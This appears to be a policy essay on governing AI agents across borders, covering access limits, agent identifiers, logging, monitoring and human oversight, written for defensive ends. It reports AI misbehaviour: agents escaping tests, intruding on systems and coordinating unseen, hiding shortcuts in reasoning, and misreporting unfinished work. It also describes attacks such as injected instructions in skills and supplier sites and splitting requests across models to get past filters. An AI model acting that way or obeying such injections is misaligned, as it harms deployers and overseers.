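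Newer models are harder to hijack, at least in familiar settings. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous version. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models at average rates of 2.9% to 3.8%. The companies used different tests, so these figures do not show whose model is safer.

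The improvement may not extend to new kinds of work. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried 140 attacks on two models working in a web browser, and none succeeded. When he planted instructions in add-on "skills" for coding agents, attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100% of the time. He concludes that developers have hardened their models mostly in the settings that attackers have targeted most. A purchasing agent that is safe on websites might still follow malicious instructions hidden in a spreadsheet.

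Gray Swan has repeated its contest through August 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new three-week round against agents as companies sell them. Better numbers should follow, but even an excellent result would not rule out a successful attack. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote about an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. Willison (2026) still advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. A norm should likewise assume that an attack might succeed, and limit what a hijacked agent can do.

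### The six-agency guidance

Governments have already agreed on some advice along these lines. On 1 May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* together with two American agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They group the risks into five categories:

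- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** an organisation sets the agent up badly, for example by checking its permissions only at start-up.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, such as blocking security updates because they require a restart.
- **Structure:** a fault spreads through connected agents and tools.
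- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or decision caused the harm.

The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

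The advice on low-risk tasks makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent limit. Taken literally, it would rule out much of what companies already do with agents. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents performed only low-risk tasks. They also recommend deploying agents in phases, expanding access and autonomy as evidence accumulates and withdrawing both after failures. Tiers would let deployers do this, provided that a named person decided each move up a tier.

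The guidance addresses government, critical infrastructure and industry, with separate advice for those who develop, sell and operate agents. Its recommendations are voluntary, so an organisation that ignores them does not break the law by doing so and does not have to explain why. Like other norms, they could still gain legal force indirectly through contracts and courts.

One advantage of basing an international norm on this text is that six agencies have already accepted its wording. But their five countries are close security partners with similar legal traditions, so their agreement is weak evidence that China, Brazil or Ghana would accept the same text, particularly if they had no part in revising it.

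### Seven access limits

A deployer could write "never spend more than €5,000" in the agent's instructions, but a prompt injection might cause the model to ignore it. The limit is much stronger if a separate program, or the bank, rejects any payment that would exceed it. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that checks each action before the agent can carry it out and blocks anything its rules do not expressly permit. In early measurements each check took less than 10 milliseconds, so the main burden is the staff time needed to write the rules and keep them current.

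**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent that installs security patches write access to its computers' entire file systems. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both, destroying evidence. An agent with permission only to install patches could not have deleted the logs. But someone has to work out what each task requires, and an agent with too little access keeps stopping. Staff then widen its permissions and seldom narrow them again. Permissions that expire unless renewed would counter this better than an annual review, which is easy to postpone.

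**Short-lived credentials** are passwords or digital keys that stop working after, say, an hour, which makes a stolen key much less useful. The organisation needs a system to issue new ones, and a long job may fail halfway through when a key expires. Extending the hour to a year, or letting the agent renew its key indefinitely, is an easy way to prevent such failures, but it weakens the protection. Even a short expiry does little if other systems continue to accept old approvals. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-service agent relies on permissions it received at start-up, so an attacker who takes over its scheduling tool can use them to reach customers' accounts.

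**Separate accounts** keep an agent's actions distinct from those of employees and other agents. If the purchasing agent uses the manager's login, nobody can easily tell who placed a suspicious order, and blocking the agent locks her out too. More accounts mean more administration and, for software priced by the user, higher fees. This limit usually fails when a website rejects the agent's account and an employee lends it their own. Outsiders still need a way to verify the identity behind an account.

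**Spending caps** limit the loss from any mistake or attack. They also delay legitimate large purchases, which is why managers raise them after a year without incidents. A cap on each order is not enough, because an agent with a €5,000 limit could still spend €490,000 by placing 100 orders of €4,900. Total spending per day or month must also have a cap. So must computing time, since an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill without buying anything.

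**Lists of approved tools and sites** protect against fakes. Attackers publish malicious tools under names close to those of real ones, and the agencies warn that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. However, an agent limited to a list may miss a cheaper supplier, and someone has to check each new version of a tool. Lists also grow, because people add entries to solve immediate problems and have no such reason to remove them. Even a short list can fail. VentureBeat reports a demonstration in which hidden instructions led an agent to send private files through an approved address. The deployer therefore has to control what the agent can send as well as where it can send it.

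**Isolation from critical systems** stops a failure in one place from reaching another. The pump manufacturer's purchasing agent doesn't need to be on the network that controls the factory's machines. Isolation is less convenient, since people or one-way links have to carry data across the gap. It tends to end when someone sets up a temporary connection and forgets to remove it. The agencies also recommend keeping logs where agents cannot write to them, which preserves the evidence if isolation fails.

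**Limits on creating further agents** prevent one set of permissions from multiplying. Some agents can start sub-agents to handle parts of a job. If each received its own €5,000 budget, ten could spend €50,000, and it would soon be hard to trace who had authorised what. The agencies would allow unapproved delegation only if it has an expiry time and a record of each grant. That slows down large jobs, which agents working in parallel can finish sooner. An agent could also get around the rule by hiring an outside agent service through an approved tool. It would be better for all the agents working on a job, wherever they come from, to share one budget and stay within the permissions of the agent that started the job.

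A spending cap protects the company that sets it, so many deployers will adopt one without any norm. They are more likely to neglect limits on creating agents and on outgoing connections, because these do more to protect people outside the company. A shared norm could therefore change deployers' behavior more on these limits than on spending caps.

### A purchasing agent's permissions

The German pump manufacturer can sort its agent's permissions by asking, for each action, whether the task needs it, whether the company can undo it, and who would bear the loss.

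| Area | Allowed | Approval needed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock records | Read stock levels and enter expected deliveries | Correct a stock count | Delete records |
| Orders | Buy from approved suppliers, up to €5,000 an order and €10,000 a month | Exceed either limit | Approve its own orders |
| Suppliers | Read approved suppliers' websites | Add a new supplier | Change a supplier's bank details |
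| Messages | Ask approved suppliers about prices and delivery | Accept new contract terms | Send passwords or production plans |
| Its own setup | Read its limits | Use a new tool | Change its limits, edit its log or create other purchasing agents |

The factory uses 150 bearings a week at €14 each, or about €9,100 a month, so the monthly limit covers routine orders but not much more. The €7,000 order for 500 bearings still needs the manager's approval. Adding a supplier is occasionally useful and takes judgment, so a person decides. The agent cannot change bank details even with approval, because doing so is never part of its job and money sent to a thief may be gone for good. An employee has to make the change and confirm it with the supplier.

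Joshi and colleagues would also attach duties to some permissions. For example, the agent could place a small order but would have to notify the manager within an hour. Their system records a deadline for each duty and alerts someone if the agent misses it.

Suppose an attacker plants text on an approved supplier's website. If the text gives a false bank account, the agent may accept it, but the payment system will reject the change. If it tells the agent to buy 350 unnecessary bearings for €4,900, the order will go through. The attacker can waste up to €10,000 a month this way, though the manager should notice well before the total gets that high, and the company can use the bearings or try to return them. The limits are weaker against leaks, because an ordinary question about delivery dates could reveal how many pumps the factory plans to make. A company that regarded those plans as secret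 would have to deny the agent access to them.

This agent belongs in tier 2, with approvals required for the few actions that would otherwise put it in tier 3. The company should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the model, because a newer version can be worse in some respects. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites researchers who found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections.

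### Staged access to models that can hack

All these limits depend on software that a skilled enough agent might break. If a model is strong at hacking, its developer can also limit who gets to use it in the first place.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in many test scores. In April 2026, the company gave the model to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public because of its hacking ability. These organisations could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software first. Such a restriction gives defenders a head start, which helps only if they use the time to repair software.

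Anthropic has since offered the same model in two versions. Anyone can use the Fable version, which has filters that block dangerous requests. The Mythos version has fewer restrictions, and organisations must apply to use it. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, with separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

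The filters hold back a considerable ability to produce attacks. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 produced a complete working attack in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for the less restricted Opus 5. Outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to get similar help from Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that they never obtained a working attack from that model alone. In four sessions they got one by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the missing steps. A filter that checks one request at a time has trouble detecting a plan spread across several conversations and two companies' models.

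Filter failures can also lead governments to restrict access to models. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls. The models returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Customers outside the US who had built agents on these models therefore depended on both Anthropic's filter and the US government's response when it failed.

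A norm could make staged access fairer and more predictable. Developers could publish the test results that trigger a restriction, the criteria for admission and a date for reviewing both. They could also admit qualified defenders from any country that agreed to the same safeguards. A hospital in Ghana may run the same software as one in Ohio, and if only the Ohio hospital can search the software for flaws, the Ghanaian hospital may not learn of them until it is attacked.

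A developer cannot stage access to an open-weight model after publishing it, so the developer would have to give defenders their head start before publication and accept that a rival might publish first.

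## Identifying agents and monitoring their activity

The Korean bearing supplier sees only an order for 500 bearings on its website, not the limits that the German pump manufacturer has put on its purchasing agent. To deal safely with an agent from another country, an outside service needs to know that the visitor is an AI agent, who is responsible for it, what it may do, and how to report a problem.

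If the supplier knows that software placed an order ten times the usual size, it can query the order, which may come from a misread table. The company's name lets it know whom to bill and, if necessary, sue. The limits of the agent's authority show whether a €7,000 order needed a manager's approval. The contact has to reach someone quickly, because an address nobody reads overnight is little use while an agent is placing an order every minute. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US standards institute and two security agencies, recommends a channel for reports from affected outsiders. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents, but it may also apply to deployers.

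Few agents supply this information today. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed do not identify themselves as AI by default, and developers design some to imitate human browsing to get past websites' bot defences. Developers also publish little that would help a service judge an agent it had recognised. They disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23.

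Deployers have a commercial motive to disguise their agents. Many websites block automated visitors, so an agent that identifies itself may lose access that a disguised competitor keeps. A norm that only required deployers to identify their agents would therefore disadvantage those that comply. Services would have to offer something in return, such as a promise not to block identified agents merely for being agents.

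### How an agent identifier would work

Alan Chan and his co-authors developed much of the idea in three papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) would give each running instance of a system its own identifier, much as every aircraft has its own registration as well as a model name. An investigator could then find the particular agent behind an incident and look up what is known about others of its kind. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds other shared systems outside the agent, such as those for reporting incidents and reversing harmful actions.

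These remain research proposals, and no agent identifier works across the internet. Some companies have built parts of such a system. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its web requests so that a site can confirm which product is visiting. The site cannot learn from the signature which customer sent the agent or what the customer allowed it to do.

A full identifier would rely on digital signatures. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In the bearings case, a German certification company could look up the pump manufacturer in the trade register and sign a statement that a certain public key belongs to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would then use its private key to sign a second statement containing its purchasing agent's public key, the agent's limits, an expiry date and a contact. A program outside the model should hold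 the agent's private key, because a model that could read the key might reveal it after a prompt injection.

Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes a format for such statements that his company, MolTrust, already uses. In his example, an agent may place orders with one shop for three months but may not open the shop's administration pages. It can make up to 20 requests an hour, between 8 am and 8 pm Zurich time, and cannot pass its authority to another agent. The statement also caps the value of each transaction and gives an address where others can check whether the issuer has withdrawn the statement.

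Issuers still have to decide how long an identity should last. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asks whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or exist only for a task. A permanent identity lets a supplier build up a history, but it also makes tracking easier and gives a thief more time to use a stolen key. One compromise would be a permanent identity for the company and a temporary one for each job its agents do.

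When the agent places an order, its program attaches both statements and signs the order together with the time and the supplier's name, so that someone who copies the message cannot reuse it later or with another supplier. The supplier's software checks the signatures and expiry dates, confirms that nobody has revoked the identifier, and compares the order with the agent's limits. Since the €7,000 order is over the agent's own €5,000 limit, it must come with the manager's signed approval.

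The supplier also has to decide whether to trust the certifier, and software cannot make that decision. A Korean business may never have heard of the German certifier, and a Ghanaian business may not find a certifier that German buyers accept. Mutual recognition of certifiers is the part of the process that most needs international agreement.

If an attacker takes over the agent, the manufacturer adds the agent's identifier to a public list of revoked ones. A supplier that downloads the list once an hour could accept the attacker's orders for up to an hour, or 20 requests under the limits in Kroehl's example. Checking the list at every order prevents this but makes trade depend on the list being online. Kroehl's system refuses any request when it cannot reach the list. That is sensible for a €7,000 order, though a supplier might take the risk for €50. Revocation must also cover any agents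 to which the compromised agent delegated work, or the attacker could continue through them.

A valid identifier does not show that an agent is behaving well, since a hijacked agent still has its key. Criminals will leave identifiers off their agents, and agents that break out of a test, as OpenAI's did before they reached Hugging Face, are unlikely to present one. Services can give unidentified visitors less access, but they often cannot distinguish an agent in an ordinary browser from a person. Requiring all visitors to prove they are human would catch some agents but inconvenience many people. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where agents can have a large effect, such as when they make payments or contact people, and a norm could start with those uses.

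### Standards work at NIST and the ITU

Two public bodies are working towards common formats, but neither has finished. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The concept paper on agent identity, published the same month, proposes a laboratory demonstration using commercially available technology. The result would be a practical guide for use inside enterprises, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*.

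The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference notice, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described it as soliciting comments, and no draft project description had appeared yet. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses for AI.) The latest step is Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a blog post of 27 October on design principles.

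Companies do not have to wait for the guide. NIST points out that existing standards for logins and certificates let an organisation give an agent a credential that works with only one service, though these standards will have to evolve. But a guide for enterprises mostly helps the German manufacturer manage its own agent and does less for the Korean supplier.

On 9 July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI to work on the cross-border problem (ITU, 2026). Its terms of reference cover how a person delegates authority to an agent, how others revoke trust in it, what audit trails it needs, and how national systems could recognise one another. The group was due to hold its first meeting in Paris on 30 November and 1 December, according to Secure Identity Alliance's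 *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026* (2026), an announcement from one of the group's supporters that also reports 400 participants from 54 countries.

A focus group prepares standards but does not adopt them. This focus group's reports will go to the ITU's security group, ITU-T Study Group 17, which has its own programme on agents. *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) lists 25 work items, 17 of them new in June 2026, and records that the study group approved none of them at its meeting that month. The focus group's second meeting is set for 19 January 2027, a day before the study group's next full meeting begins.

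The terms of reference also exclude AI governance and the protocols that agents use. The focus group could therefore describe a good identifier without saying which agents must carry one, and governments would have to decide that in a norm. They could list the four pieces of information a service needs and accept any format that includes them. Deployers could then start with existing certificates and change to an ITU format later, without a new negotiation.

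### What to record and who may ask for it

The supplier can use the identifier to find out whom to ask when an order goes wrong, but the manufacturer can answer only if it has kept records. A payment record shows that money left the account, but to explain why the agent ordered 5,000 bearings, the manufacturer also needs to know which model was running, what the agent read beforehand, which tools it used, what they returned and who approved the order. These details would show whether the agent misread the stock table, the table was wrong, or a web page contained planted instructions.

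The agent's written reasoning can also help with monitoring, if it is still informative. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can lead it to hide shortcuts instead of avoiding them. This is a reason for a norm of keeping reasoning readable.

No international rule fixes who should hold such records or for how long. For agents in tiers 2 and 3, a norm could start with something like this:

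| Record | Who holds it | How long | Who may ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, payments and approvals | The deployer and the outside service, each separately | One year | Either party to the transaction, and regulators |
| Tool use and changes to permissions | The deployer, where the agent cannot alter it | Six months | The deployer's regulator and appointed investigators |
| Full text that the agent read and wrote | The deployer or the developer | 30 days, or longer after a suspected incident | Investigators of a named incident |
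| Customer account, model version and amount of use | The developer or the cloud host | One year | Authorities with a justified request |

The EU's AI Act also usually requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The Hugging Face case shows why deleting all logs after a month would be too soon. OpenAI's agents had been compromising its own systems since May, but OpenAI did not identify them as the intruders until 20 July. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would by then have lost the first weeks of evidence. Developers testing models with strong hacking ability should therefore keep the full text for six months too.

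The Korean supplier should be able to ask the manufacturer directly for entries about its own order. If Korean investigators want more, they would normally go through the German authorities, who can judge the request under German law. These requests often take months, so a norm should separate preserving records from handing them over. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already does this by letting one member ask another to have data preserved quickly, for at least 60 days, while the requesting member prepares its formal request.

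Even a company that wants to comply may face contradictory orders. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) argues that the European Union, the United States and China are developing incompatible rules, some of which a single company cannot satisfy at once. One country might demand a log that another forbids the company to export. Sending only the entries about one incident makes such conflicts rarer but cannot prevent them all.

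### Why the operator's own records are not enough

A deployer that has caused harm has a motive to delete its logs or leave things out of them. An honest deployer's records can also be wrong, because a faulty agent may report an unfinished task as finished, and an agent with too much access may be able to change its own log. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had to rely on data that OpenAI chose to provide. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether records are complete if they have nothing to compare them with.

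In a transaction, the other party also keeps a record. If the manufacturer's log shows an order for 500 bearings and the supplier's shows 5,000, at least one is wrong, and the bank's record of the payment may show which. In Kroehl's system, both parties sign a record of each interaction, so neither can later alter it unnoticed. The system then publishes a digital fingerprint of the records, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits them.

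Signatures and fingerprints protect only what the parties recorded. They cannot reveal a transaction that both parties agreed to leave out, or show that a signed entry is false. Kroehl is describing his own company's product, and he acknowledges that one organisation runs its registry. A simpler version, in which the supplier and the bank keep their ordinary records for a year, would catch many of the same discrepancies.

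Agents that a developer uses internally are harder to check, since there may be no supplier or bank to confirm what they did. A cloud host could confirm how much computing power the developer used, but usually not what for. In those cases, outside auditors have to corroborate the log by examining both it and the systems that produced it.

### The problem of false alarms

Monitoring a single agent means comparing what it does with what its deployer has authorised. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to route an agent's network access through a monitored gateway. If the purchasing agent contacted a site unrelated to bearings, software at the gateway could alert someone with the authority to stop the agent.

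Harmful sessions are probably rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a million sessions are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful sessions while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. It produces 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes a person 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 250 hours, and the detector still misses one harmful session. Staff who find nothing in a hundred alarms in a row are likely to start dismissing them.

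A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it examines only the flagged sessions, again catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. That is few enough to review, but the system now misses two harmful sessions instead of one. Two detectors that look for the same suspicious words would do much worse, because they would tend to misjudge the same sessions.

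Deployers can also monitor fewer sessions. If 50,000 of the million sessions involve tier 3 agents, and all 10 harmful sessions are among them, the original detector gives 9 true alarms and 50 false ones. Access tiers thus make monitoring more accurate as well as cheaper. But this example assumes that low-tier agents do no harm, which is too optimistic, particularly when many of them act together.

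### Patterns across many agents

Distributed-agent risk requires a different kind of monitoring because each session may look harmless by itself. Suppose 200 manufacturers use agents built on the same model, and all the agents misread an ambiguous delivery notice as a sign of shortage. Each orders 550 bearings instead of 500. The extra 50 cost €700, too little to concern any purchasing manager, but together the agents have ordered 10,000 unneeded bearings. Checking each agent against its permissions would not reveal the problem.

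Agents can also generate far more activity than people can read. Kroehl cites one marketplace where 69,000 bots carried out 165 million transactions worth $50 million, or about 30 cents each. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those transactions would raise 165,000 false alarms. Monitors have to track aggregate measures instead, such as how many agents change their behaviour in the same hour, or how much of a market depends on one model.

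No single organisation can see all agent activity. A developer can see activity on its own model but not on a rival's, a bank sees payments without the reasons for them, and a marketplace sees only its own trades. Each could regularly report counts of active agents, types of action and sudden increases, without customers' names or session text. A regulator or research institute could combine the counts and ask for details only when something looked wrong. This would give some warning of the bearings problem, but nobody yet knows what normal activity among millions of agents looks like, so the first thresholds would be guesses.

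Counting agents does not reveal which agent is working for which. Agents increasingly hand tasks to one another through common protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent, in which each agent publishes a card listing its abilities. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that these handovers cross organisational boundaries without any accountability that others can verify. If every agent passed on a number identifying the job, and its software digitally signed each handover, investigators could use the companies' logs to trace the chain of agents across companies and countries.

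ITU plans to study how observed behaviour could show that an agent no longer deserves trust, and ITU-T Study Group 17 has begun work on controls for groups of agents. Meanwhile, deployers can follow the advice of NIST, NSA and CISA to restrict communication between agents to intended channels. This makes it easier to notice agents coordinating in ways nobody set up, as more than a thousand OpenAI agents did.

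### Privacy, surveillance and trade secrets

Each false alarm may lead a stranger to read an innocent person's session. In the million-session example, reviewers would read about a thousand innocent sessions to find nine harmful ones. Reading an agent's sessions is more intrusive than reading a record of web searches, since a personal assistant may handle someone's medical appointments, bank account and private messages in one afternoon. Chan, Ezell and colleagues themselves recognise that more visibility into agents can threaten privacy and concentrate power.

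Pseudonymous identifiers partly address this objection. An issuer could give a person's agent a different number for each shop. The shop would know that somebody is responsible for the agent without knowing who, and two shops could not link their records by comparing numbers. The issuer would keep the person's name and reveal it only under a court order. This works less well where delivery addresses or payment cards identify the customer anyway, and it offers little protection from a government that controls the issuer. People should therefore be able to choose among issuers, including foreign ones, and an agent that only reads public pages should not need an identifier.

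Deleting records after a limited time also reduces the harm, because nobody can steal or demand a record that no longer exists. But it makes failures that come to light slowly harder to investigate. Keeping the bare record of actions longer than the text of conversations is a reasonable compromise, provided that deletion stops when an incident is suspected. Investigators will still sometimes lose useful evidence.

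Companies worry instead that competitors or foreign governments will see their agents' logs. The purchasing agent's log, for example, contains prices, suppliers and production plans. The supplier needs only the entries about its own order, and an auditor can read the rest on the manufacturer's premises without taking a copy. The public must still trust the auditor, just as readers of METR's report on Anthropic must trust METR about the evidence the company redacted. A norm could let companies keep trade secrets out of published reports but not let them withhold the same material from investigators.

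The objection to surveillance is strongest against a single international database of agent activity. Such a database would hold private information about thousands of companies and millions of people, and one break-in or change of government could expose all of it. Companies could instead keep their own detailed records and respond to requests from investigators in other countries, which would slow some investigations but avoid that danger.

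## Keeping people able to oversee and stop agents

An alarm about an agent is useful only if someone can assess it in time and has the power to act. Guidance on agents usually calls this human oversight. That phrase covers both an engineer who checks every command and a manager who skims a monthly report, so a norm that required oversight without defining it would be almost impossible to break.

### Four forms of oversight

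The four forms in the table range from approval of every action to review afterwards, and each leaves different evidence for an inspector.

| Form | Suitable tasks | How it usually fails | What an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Short jobs, and an agent's first weeks | People approve out of habit | How many deliberately planted errors the reviewers caught |
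| Approval of irreversible or costly actions | Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders | Harm builds up from actions below the threshold | The list of actions, and the number of requests per reviewer |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | Long jobs whose early mistakes people can still undo | The agent acts faster than the supervisor notices | The time from alarm to stop in the latest test |
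| Review afterwards | Frequent, harmless and reversible work | The damage is done, or the log is too long to follow | The size of the sample, and the errors found and corrected |

Requiring approval for every action is less safe than it looks, because most requests are harmless and people get used to saying yes. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This doesn't prove that users were careless, since the requests they approved may have deserved it. But Willison also thinks confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

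IMDA suggests that deployers track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long each review takes. Few rejections and very quick reviews may be signs of rubber-stamping, although an excellent agent would produce the same numbers. A better test is to occasionally plant a wrong request and see which reviewers catch it. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, occasionally adding the image of a weapon to a bag's scan.

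Reviewers also need to understand the work they are checking. Passi and Singh (2026), researchers at the institute Data & Society, observed a biology laboratory that tests coding agents. Their paper, *The Oversight Fallacy*, describes one agent that had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, the result was close enough to pass the laboratory's numerical check, and the team found the error only when it examined the agent's steps.

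Examining the steps takes time. Passi and Singh also cite an experiment in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question. The log was 7,230 words long, about half an hour's reading, so a reviewer with a minute per request could not have read it. The request itself has to include the facts the reviewer needs. If the German pump manufacturer's agent tried to order 5,000 bearings instead of 500, the request could show that the order would raise stock to 36 weeks' supply, against a target of six. The purchasing manager would see the mistake in seconds without opening the log.

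Requiring approval for only some actions also makes it harder to decide how far one approval extends. In an example from IMDA, a developer using Tencent's coding agent approves a harmless command for fetching documentation. A later command begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file. Tencent's software can detect the addition and prompt the developer for approval again. A norm should likewise limit each approval to a particular action and require a new approval when the action changes.

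### How the threshold decides the staffing

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes 500 actions a day, or 500,000 in total. If 4% of the actions need approval and each approval takes a minute, reviewers have 20,000 minutes of work a day, which would take about 42 people working eight hours each. The table shows how the number of reviewers changes with the approval threshold and the time per request.

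| Share of actions needing approval | Approvals a day | Reviewers at one minute each | Reviewers at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500,000 | 1,042 | 5,208 |
| 4% | 20,000 | 42 | 208 |
| 0.8% | 4,000 | 8 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1 | 5 |

A duty to approve every action would require more reviewers than agents, which amounts to a ban. If 4% of actions needed approval, the company could formally comply, but each reviewer would decide 480 requests a day without a break. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer would have to spot one about every two days among hundreds of harmless ones. If only 0.8% needed approval, the same 42 reviewers could spend five minutes on each request. The company would then rely on records and reversal for the 16,000 actions that no longer needed approval.

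A review team sized for the average load would also fall behind at busy times. If half of the 20,000 requests arrived within one hour, 42 reviewers would need about four hours to clear them, and the agents would either wait or act without approval. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. Overloaded supervisors are unreachable in practice, so the same default should apply when the review queue is full.

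Reviewers' workload depends on how much each approval covers. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, sets the level of human oversight for whole IT requests rather than single actions. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. If each approval in the example above covered a plan of 20 actions, the 20,000 approvals would fall to 1,000, and the 42 reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each plan. This works only if software then prevents the agent from departing from the plan.

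A company short of reviewers will be tempted to raise the threshold for requiring approval until its staff can cope. The norm should therefore fix which kinds of action need approval and let the number of agents depend on the number of reviewers. It could also require deployers to record how many requests each reviewer handles, which an inspector can check far more easily than whether oversight was "meaningful".

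### How people supervise agents now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes figures on Claude Code use from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless users change the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

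That is plausible, but the 9% could also reflect harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users, most of them programmers, may supervise agents far better than an office clerk would. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so an interruption does not necessarily mean that someone prevented harm.

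Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

Claude made these estimates and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test and undo a change. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so a company whose agents email customers all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions than 0.8%.

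Agents can also stop themselves to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. These pauses are useful but cannot replace a person's power to intervene, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may not recognize that it needs to ask.

Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action. It sells agents and benefits from that advice, but the staffing example also supports it. The argument is much weaker against requiring approval of irreversible actions, since that rule would cover only 0.8% of actions.

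Interviews by the OECD suggest that many organisations already limit what agents can do without human approval. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports that none of 25 organisations in 11 countries gave agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let an agent work alone up to a set point and then required review or approval. They mostly used agents for structured tasks where people could check the result and where errors were limited or reversible.

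The sample is small and probably skewed towards organisations with better oversight, since those that had lost track of their agents had little reason to volunteer. According to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), the OECD approached 74 organisations and 25 took part, nine of them Japanese. The study took no measurements. The interviews show that approval at checkpoints is workable in several countries, but not how common it is or how well reviewers do it.

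### A duty to be able to stop

If the 1,000 agents in the staffing example did all their work in eight hours, they would together take about 17 actions a second. They would take about 10,000 more actions if stopping them took ten minutes, and about 520 if it took 30 seconds. A norm that asked deployers to stop agents "promptly" would let deployers decide which of these was fast enough.

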